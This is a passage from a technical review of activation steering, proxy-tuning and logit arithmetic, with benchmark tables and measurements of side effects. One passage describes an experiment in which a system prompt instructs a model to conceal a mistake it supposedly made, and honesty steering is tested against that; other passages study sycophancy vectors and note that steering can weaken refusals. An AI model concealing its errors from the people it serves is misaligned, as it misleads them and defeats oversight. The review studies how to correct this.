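| 14B base, general vector from 4B | 71.3 | 82.4 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| 14B post-trained | 67.8 | 80.1 | 27.9 | 37.8 |

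The best result is on AGIEval Math, where the 14B model rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the post-trained 14B model's 67.8%. But the post-trained 14B model seems to have done unusually badly on these tests. It scored below the post-trained 4B model on all four, and below its base version on Minerva Math. The researchers did not use the usual chat formats for post-trained models, which may have lowered its scores.

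The post-trained 4B model that supplied the vector is a more useful comparison, because anyone using the vector already has that model. It beat the steered 14B model on three of the four tests and takes less compute to run. The steered model did better on Minerva Math, scoring 39.2% against 31.5%, which suggests that steering the larger model can still be worthwhile on some problems.

Across all four model families, steering with vectors from instruction-tuned models lowered 10 of 96 scores, by at most 3.3 points. The general vector from the 14B model slightly lowered the 4B model's average score. Transfer from small models to large ones usually worked better than the reverse. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest this is because a large model contains most of a small model's mechanisms, so a direction from the small model can act on those mechanisms in the large one.

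They also describe UNLOCK as "non-destructive", but they show only that it did little harm to mathematical ability in models that could already reason. Every benchmark in the paper and its appendices tests mathematics, including word problems, so the experiments don't measure side effects on unrelated abilities, such as writing code or following instructions.

### Adding a change in logits

Proxy-tuning, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the model's output probabilities rather than its activations. It adapts a 2021 method for controlling features such as toxicity and sentiment. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Using Small Language Models* (Mitchell et al., 2024) describes a similar technique called "up-scaling".

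Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so the proxy-tuning formula given earlier can also be written in terms of the probabilities of the large model $M$ and the tuned and untuned small models, $M^+$ and $M^-$:

$$p(v) \;\propto\; p_M(v)\left(\frac{p_{M^+}(v)}{p_{M^-}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The optional strength $\alpha$ is usually 1. At that strength, if tuning doubled the small model's probability for a token, the method doubles the large model's probability for it, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

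Suppose a model has just finished a step in a problem, and its next word could be "So", "Now" or "Wait". After tuning, the small model stops to check its work more often.

| Token | Large model's logit | Small model, untuned | Small model, tuned | Combined logit | Large model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 21% |
| Now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 24% | 21% |
| Wait | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 9% | 58% |

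For "Wait", the combined logit is 0 + 1 − (−1) = 2. The tuned small model gives all three tokens the same probability, but tuning raised its probability for "Wait" from about 4% to 33%. Adding the corresponding change in logits to the large model's logits makes "Wait" the most likely token.

The models can come from different families, but they need a shared vocabulary because the subtraction happens token by token. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* relaxes this requirement by matching tokens across vocabularies by similarity of spelling, once, before the models run. A small Qwen model could then guide models from three other families, and it raised the accuracy of EXAONE-3.5-32B on a set of mathematics problems by 25.9 points.

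### How much of the training gain transfers

Liu and colleagues combined Llama 2 70B with small models of 7 billion weights, each tuned for chat, code, or a single task. The table gives scores in per cent. For Python, a problem counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts works.

| Test and type of tuning | Large, untuned | Small, tuned | Combined | Large, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, chat | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
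| School mathematics, single task | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| Trivia, single task | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Python functions, code | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |

The combination beat the small tuned model on all four, but only narrowly on Python. With the 13-billion-weight Llama as the large model, it solved 65.7% of the Python problems, fewer than the small code model solved alone. Someone considering proxy-tuning should therefore test the small model by itself first.

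For chat tuning, Liu and colleagues report that the method closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models, averaged over five measures, but only 53% on school mathematics. The average is high partly because the combined model almost matched the tuned one at avoiding toxic text and answering open-ended requests.

They also suggest that proxy-tuning may preserve knowledge better than ordinary tuning. When asked misleading questions, the combined 70B model gave truthful answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the tuned model. The untuned model was truthful 60.0% of the time, so the 92.3% mostly reflects new behaviour rather than preserved knowledge. On a multiple-choice version of the same test, the tuned model did better, scoring 68.3% compared with 59.2% for the combined model.

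Newer versions transfer long reasoning, in which a model tries several approaches and checks its own work. *RAST* (2025) takes the logit difference from a small model before and after RL. The method in *Logit Arithmetic*, called ThinkLogit, used a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to guide Qwen2.5-32B. These are average scores over six tests of mathematics, science and coding:

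| Model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Small guide alone | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B alone | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with ThinkLogit | 42.5 |
| 32B model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 51.7 |
| 32B model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 60.2 |

ThinkLogit helped where simpler methods failed. Putting one long worked example in the prompt made the large model's answers longer but less accurate, and replacing the model's end-of-answer signal with "Wait" often made it repeat the same conclusion. But fine-tuning a 32B model on only 1,000 examples gave more than twice the gain of ThinkLogit. The study did not measure how much that fine-tuning damaged other abilities, which would matter when choosing between the two methods.

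Gains were smaller when the large model could already reason at length. A guide improved by RL raised a 32B reasoning model's score from 45.8% to 47.5% on one year of the AIME competition and from 35.0% to 37.9% on another, gains of less than one problem each.

### When the guide is the weak point

Logit arithmetic depends on the small model's training, which can go wrong. In one experiment, the researchers trained the guide further on 10,000 pairs of mathematics answers. In each pair, one of the two models had solved the problem and the other had failed, and the guide learned to prefer the correct answer. This raised the combined model's average from 42.5% to 43.5%, but lowered its coding score from 54.1% to 52.4%. The drop is small for a test with 200 problems, but the researchers think training only on mathematics limited the benefit for coding.

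Training the small guide model with SFT on the large model's own correct answers did much more harm. On one mathematics competition, it lowered the combined model's score from 62.2% to 44.7%, below the 57.2% that the large model scored alone. These answers were short, so the guide may have lost some of the long reasoning it was meant to pass on. If so, forgetting in the guide harmed the large model through the guide's logits.

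### Running cost

Applying a precomputed steering vector takes very little computation, since the model only adds and rescales a list of numbers at each layer. Logit arithmetic takes more because it runs three models for every token. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the 13B Llama took about 2.4 times as long to generate an answer as an ordinary tuned model, and the 70B took about 1.5 times as long. The relative slowdown is smaller for larger models because the two helper models make up a smaller share of the work. ThinkLogit slowed Qwen2.5-32B from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second.

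Much of this delay comes from running the models one after another. Running them in parallel removes most of it but may require more hardware. Both UNLOCK and ThinkLogit also make answers longer, so each question takes more computation regardless of the speed per token.

Proxy-tuning saves time in training. On the same hardware, fine-tuning all the weights of the 7B Llama took about a fifteenth as long as training the 70B model with LoRA. But LoRA gave better results on the 70B model, scoring 75.3% on trivia and 63.0% on mathematics, compared with 62.7% and 53.9% for proxy-tuning.

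The helpers are unnecessary if the aim is only to change style. An and colleagues count how much more often each token appears in texts of the desired style, such as polite texts, than in other texts. At each step, their method considers only tokens to which the model already gives a high probability, and adds a fixed bonus to the logits of those most typical of the style. When Llama 3.1 8B used this method to rewrite texts for a chosen reading level, a language model judge placed 84.5% at the right level, compared with 37.1% with only a prompt. But token counts contain no information about how to solve a problem, so this method can't transfer a skill such as mathematics.

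### Bringing out an ability or adding one

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that UNLOCK, like prompting, can bring out a dormant ability but cannot add an absent one. Their clearest evidence comes from Gemma-2, where asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the 9B model's average by 48.2 points and the 2B model's by about 2, and UNLOCK showed the same pattern. With Gemma-3-4B, which is weak at mathematics before post-training, UNLOCK raised accuracy on AGIEval Math from 15.5% to at most 17.4%, compared with 62.0% for the post-trained version.

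The changes in the models' answers also look more like better use of existing abilities than new knowledge. Steered models more often began with phrases such as "To solve the" or "Step 1", repeated themselves less, and put the final answer in the required format.

It is hard to tell a dormant ability from an absent one. Concluding that an ability is absent only because steering failed to produce it is circular, and steering can fail for other reasons. On school mathematics, OLMo-2-7B reached 63.4% with a direction from the 1B model but only 36.1% with one from the 13B model. Its weights were the same both times, so the lower score reflects a poor vector or alignment, not a missing ability. Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions don't fully explain the results. They expected an ability that a prompt can bring out to transfer more easily than one that needs post-training,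 yet step-by-step reasoning transferred poorly to Gemma-2-2B while advanced mathematics transferred well to Qwen3.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) separates reasoning skills from the decision to use them. The researchers feed a reasoning model's answers to a base model and find the tokens where the two disagree. They train one vector for each kind of reasoning step to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token. While the base model writes, signals from the reasoning model determine when to switch each vector on. They argue that if this hybrid performs nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model already had the skills and post-training mainly taught it when to use them. One weakness of this argument is that the vectors are trained on the reasoning model's output and may carry some of its skill.

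Logit arithmetic is less limited to dormant abilities. UNLOCK uses the same steering vector for every question, so the vector can hardly contain the answers to many different ones. In logit arithmetic, a small tuned model computes a new correction for every token based on the question, so it can supply information that the large model never had. Liu and colleagues tested this with questions about news from after GPT-3.5's training data ended. They trained a small Llama on relevant articles and used it to adjust GPT-3.5's choice among four options. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the small model scored only 37.2% by itself. The gain is small, but at least some of it probably came from facts absent from GPT-3.5's weights.

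Repeated attempts are another way to look for dormant abilities, because a model that can solve a problem should succeed occasionally. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen2.5-32B with ThinkLogit solved more problems in four attempts than Qwen2.5-32B alone solved in sixteen. With the further-trained guide, the lead at sixteen attempts was about 17 percentage points, or five problems. The guide may have added some ability, or it may have made extremely rare correct solutions much more common. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell which. Letting the large model try each of those problems thousands of times on its own would be a better test, because it could reveal solutions that the model finds only very rarely.

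## Checking what steering does to other abilities

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested UNLOCK only on mathematics, so anyone using such a vector in a general assistant still has to test its effect on other abilities. Other researchers have measured side effects in detail, mostly for vectors that change a model's behavior, such as making it more honest or less flattering. Their test procedure should also work for vectors that transfer a skill, although the size of the side effects may differ.

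### How to run the test

1. Choose a test of the wanted behaviour or skill and a fixed list of unrelated tests, including some with written answers. Set aside part of every test for the end.
2. Make the vector from separate examples.
3. Steer at several layers and strengths, and measure the effect on the target and the loss on the unrelated tests each time.
4. Plot the effect against the loss, and discard any setting that another one beats on both.
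5. Run the same tests with a plain prompt that asks for the behaviour, and add the result to the plot.
6. Fix one setting and test it on the questions set aside.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, followed a similar procedure, but without the prompt. The experiment used four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights and seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Raj steered each behaviour up and down, which gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. For each behaviour, Raj first chose the layer where steering had the largest effect, then looked for the strength $\alpha$ that changed the behaviour most while satisfying

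$$\min_k\ \text{LCB}\big[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\big] \ge -\epsilon.$$

$\Delta A_k$ is the change in accuracy on protected test $k$, and LCB is the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. The three protected tests covered general knowledge, science and common sense. The loss budget $\epsilon$ was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A setting "survived" if it still changed the behaviour on new questions and met the budget on all three tests.

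| Loss budget (points) | Combinations with a usable strength | Survived on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the one-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, so nearly all the failures were on the protected tests. Some of those failures may reflect the size of the tests rather than a real loss of ability. Two of the tests had 1,500 questions each. If steering changes 3% of the answers on such a test, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the score stays the same, but the lower end of the confidence interval for the change is still nearly a point below zero. Guaranteeing a loss of less than one point therefore requires a much larger test.

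Raj also checked that the vectors did more than disturb the model. Random directions hardly changed the target behaviours, even though they disturbed unrelated outputs as much as the vectors did.

### Steering compared with a prompt

A plain prompt is a natural comparison for steering because it also leaves the weights unchanged. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 steering methods with LoRA, SFT and two kinds of prompt. Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights had to express concepts from a set of 500 in their answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept.

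The eleven measures of side effects covered fluency, relevance to the question, following precise instructions, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias (two measures) and the handling of harmful requests (two measures). The researchers rescaled each loss by its range and averaged all eleven. On both models, every steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than the better prompt also had larger average side effects.

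These are some of the results for the smaller model on English prompts, with all scores on the 0-to-2 scale:

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| One fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

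A-PSR, a trained method that steers at every layer and adjusts the strength for each token, had the largest gain in the table. Steering may therefore be worth its side effects when someone needs a concept expressed very strongly. The difference of averages, the simplest way to make a vector, did worse than the tailored prompt on all three measures. Training the vector generally worked better than only computing it from activations.

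The prompts also had side effects. The fixed template reduced relevance as much as LoRA did. This suggests that libraries of advice such as TED's need the same tests as steering vectors.

The comparison may favour prompts, because the 500 concepts, unlike some skills, are easy to describe in a few words. The choice of layer may also have weakened the results of some steering methods. The single-layer methods all used layer 20, about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model, while Raj's search selected layers between about 35% and 70% of the way through.

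### How strength changes the result

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, report much smaller side effects for most tasks. Their method makes vectors automatically from the questions a model answers correctly and incorrectly. They applied it to three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and measured how each vector changed accuracy on MMLU. Averaged over the three models and three versions of the method, the changes in percentage points were roughly:

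| Task used to make the vector | Change on that task | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias (ten tasks) | +7 | −1 |
| Moral common sense | +4 | −1 |
| Justice | +3 | −2 |
| Deontology (duties and excuses) | +6 | −6 |
| TruthfulQA | +19 | −13 |
| Sycophancy | +39 | −21 |

Cui and Chen report negligible losses except for TruthfulQA and sycophancy, but the deontology vectors also lowered MMLU scores about as much as they raised scores on their own task. For the bias tasks, one model had losses of up to 8 points that don't show in the averages.

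They traced the largest losses to high steering strengths, which went up to 8 for TruthfulQA and 32 for sycophancy. Limiting the strength to 5 reduced the average loss on these two tasks to 9 points. They recommend a strength of about 1. Their search had chosen the layer and strength only by accuracy on the target task. Some fine-tuning studies selected checkpoints the same way and ended up with ones that had forgotten a lot.

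High steering strengths probably also explain much of the poor result in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025). The paper steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of famous people. A judge gave the steered answers an average of 44.0 out of 100 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for answers from prompted models.

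These averages cover all trials, apparently including steering strengths up to 20. As the strength rose, the wanted trait grew stronger and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Many trials therefore used settings that a sensible search would reject, so the averages are a better measure of the damage from careless steering than of the damage at the best setting.

Steering also worked much better for some behaviours than for others. It scored 90.8 on personality traits, where prompting the same model scored 87.9, but only 51.4 on public figures, where prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a model's tendencies but doesn't supply knowledge well. UNLOCK similarly seems to bring out abilities rather than add them.

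The strengths in different studies are not comparable, because vectors and activations differ in length. Raj therefore also reports a relative strength,

$$\eta = \frac{\text{length of the added vector}}{\text{typical length of the activation}}.$$

Adding a vector of length 5 to an activation of length 50 gives $\eta = 0.1$, whatever factor the experimenter used to scale the vector to that length. Across Raj's settings, $\eta$ correlated at 0.82 with the damage to the models' predictions of ordinary text.

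*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates the activation within a plane instead of adding a vector to it. For example, a quarter turn in the plane of the first two axes changes (3, 4, 12) to (−4, 3, 12). The rotation preserves the activation's length, as UNLOCK does, but it also leaves the components outside the plane unchanged. It can still harm abilities that depend on directions within the plane.

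Vu and Nguyen report that models from several families largely kept their general performance under rotation. They tested this on six benchmarks with 100 questions each, so a fall of two or three points on any one benchmark would be hard to detect.

### Which layers and tokens to change

The best layer to steer varies between models. In Raj's experiments, it was 35–52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, but 63–70% of the way through Qwen2.5. A layer that worked well in one model is therefore only a starting point for the search in another. A poorly chosen layer can require stronger steering to get the same effect, with more side effects.

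An operator can also choose to steer every token, including the prompt's, or only the answer's. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested both on Llama-3.3-70B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. The system prompt told the model to conceal a mistake it had supposedly made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the researchers steered it towards honesty. Without steering, a judge scored its honesty at 24 out of 100. Adding the steering vector to every token raised the score to 75, while adding the same vector only to the answer's tokens raised it to 38.

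The honesty vector therefore seems to work largely by changing how the model processes its instructions. Answer-only steering left the text slightly more coherent (91 compared with 89). The researchers ran their capability tests on Llama with every token steered, so it is unclear how much of the damage answer-only steering would avoid.

### Multiple-choice and written answers

Raj's three protected tests don't require the model to write anything, and they did not detect some of the damage. With settings chosen for the three-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Each setting was tested on only 64 GSM8K questions, so the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases, but the average suggests a real problem.

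The target behaviour can also change when the model has to write. Raj chose the settings with two-option questions, then scored free-form answers from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

The sycophancy vector worked as intended. The hallucination vector appeared to make models hallucinate more whether it was used to steer them toward hallucination or away from it, so an operator who relied on the two-option test and steered against hallucination could have increased it. In 12 of 288 sets of answers, all from Llama 3.1, at least one answer ran on without ending even after Raj raised the length limit. Raj removed these sets before scoring, so the scores leave out some of the worst failures.

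Long conversations and other languages are also worth testing. Herbster and colleagues found that adding a fixed vector made Llama repeat itself more from turn to turn. Yang and colleagues made vectors from English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the difference-of-averages vectors, the concept score rose as much as in English, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61.

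Multiple-choice tests are still necessary. In Herbster and colleagues' steering experiments, MMLU was more sensitive than two capability tests that score written answers, although it barely detected the damage in Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

### Whether side effects can be foreseen

Measuring every side effect takes a lot of work, so it would help to know which ones to check. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour affects others. They used three models with 4 to 12 billion weights and a list of 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and taking the initiative. Vectors for 47 to 52 of these behaviours worked reliably, depending on the model.

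For each of 67 behaviours, the researchers steered each model at five strengths and sampled four answers per prompt at each strength, using up to 96 prompts. This produced about 128,000 answers per model. A judge then scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. The side effect of behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is the average slope of $j$'s score as the steering strength of $i$ increases.

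On average, steering one behaviour reliably changed 22 to 33 others. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths. Most of the variation followed one pattern, in which vectors made answers either more elaborate or more terse. Many of these changes are harmless, since a longer explanation doesn't mean the model has lost an ability. But steering towards a harmless goal can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, so refusals should be tested too.

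A common shortcut is to compare the directions of two vectors, assuming that similar vectors have similar effects. Ong and colleagues found that similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with reliable effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Raj found that similarity gave some indication of whether a side effect would be positive or negative, but almost no indication of its size.

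Ong and colleagues' own forecast follows the vector through the model:

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

Here $v_i$ is the steering vector for behaviour $i$. The matrix $W$ predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer, and $r_j$ is a direction used to detect behaviour $j$ at the later layer. The researchers fitted $W$ and $r_j$ to at most about 2,000 ordinary answers per model, without steering.

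The forecast effect of steering towards behaviour A on behaviour B can differ from that of steering towards B on A. Suppose A has the direction (1, 0) and B has (0, 1), both for steering and for detection, and $W$ rotates every vector a quarter turn anticlockwise. The vector for A becomes (0, 1), so steering towards A raises B, while the vector for B becomes (−1, 0), so steering towards B lowers A. The similarity of the two vectors is zero, which would wrongly suggest that steering towards one behaviour doesn't affect the other.

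For the 10% of side effects that the method predicted would be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A simple average of how much other vectors had changed the same behaviour identified the largest effects more accurately than the method did, but computing that average requires steering experiments.

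The forecast can therefore help someone decide which behaviours to test first, but the tests are still needed because about a quarter of its strongest predictions had the wrong sign. It covers behaviours that a judge can score in a model's answers, and the study did not check whether it predicts falls in accuracy on mathematics or knowledge tests.

### Switching steering on only when needed

Cui and Chen recommend turning steering off whenever the model is not doing the target task, but this protects performance on other requests only if the switch works. Herbster and colleagues' experiments show what happens when it fails.

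Two of their methods decide separately for each token whether to steer. They compute the activation's position $\rho$ along the honesty direction $\hat v$ and leave the token alone if $\rho$ is above a boundary $b$. Below the boundary, one method moves the activation to a fixed target $t$, and the other reflects it across the boundary with strength $\alpha$:

$$\text{fixed target: } h' = h + (t-\rho)\,\hat v \qquad\qquad \text{mirror: } h' = h + 2\alpha(b-\rho)\,\hat v$$

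The researchers compared both methods with adding the same vector to every token. In a second experiment, they used a system prompt to make the model dismissive and steered it towards compassion. Llama-3.3-70B scored 82.2% on MMLU without steering.

| Method | Honesty (24 before) | MMLU with honesty steering (%) | Compassion (25 before) | MMLU with compassion steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same vector for every token | 75 | About 69 | 78 | About 75 |
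| Fixed target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

In Llama, honesty steering with the fixed-target method lowered MMLU by 16 points, more than steering every token did. Herbster and colleagues found that neutral text, such as exam questions, often fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method steered text that had nothing wrong with it. They had set the boundary using only honest and dishonest answers to 50 scenarios. Including neutral text might have prevented the mistake. The method did not have this problem in Qwen3.6-27B.

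The mirror method makes such mistakes less harmful. Suppose the boundary is at 0, the target is at 5 and a neutral token is at −0.1. The fixed-target method moves the token by 5.1. The mirror method moves it by 0.2 at a strength of 1, and by 0.8 at the strength of 4 used for honesty. The mirror method kept much more of the model's knowledge but restored less honesty.

Another option is to decide once per request. If a share $q$ of requests needs the skill, the average benefit per request is

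$$q(1-u)\,G - (1-q)\,f\,S,$$

where $G$ is the gain when steering is on and needed, $S$ is the side effect on other requests, $u$ is the share of needed activations that the switch misses, and $f$ is the share of other requests on which it turns steering on by mistake. Suppose 10% of requests need the skill, the gain is 20 points and the side effect is 16.4 points, as on MMLU. Leaving steering on all the time costs an average of 12.8 points per request. A switch that misses 10% of the relevant requests and wrongly activates on 5% of the others gives an average benefit of 1.1 points. If it wrongly activates on more than about 12% of the others, the model does better with no steering at all.

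Even if steering is switched on only for requests that need it, it can still affect the other abilities those requests require. For example, a model asked for an honest account of an error in a company's books has to do the arithmetic with the honesty vector switched on. The tests should therefore include questions that require both the target behaviour and an older ability.
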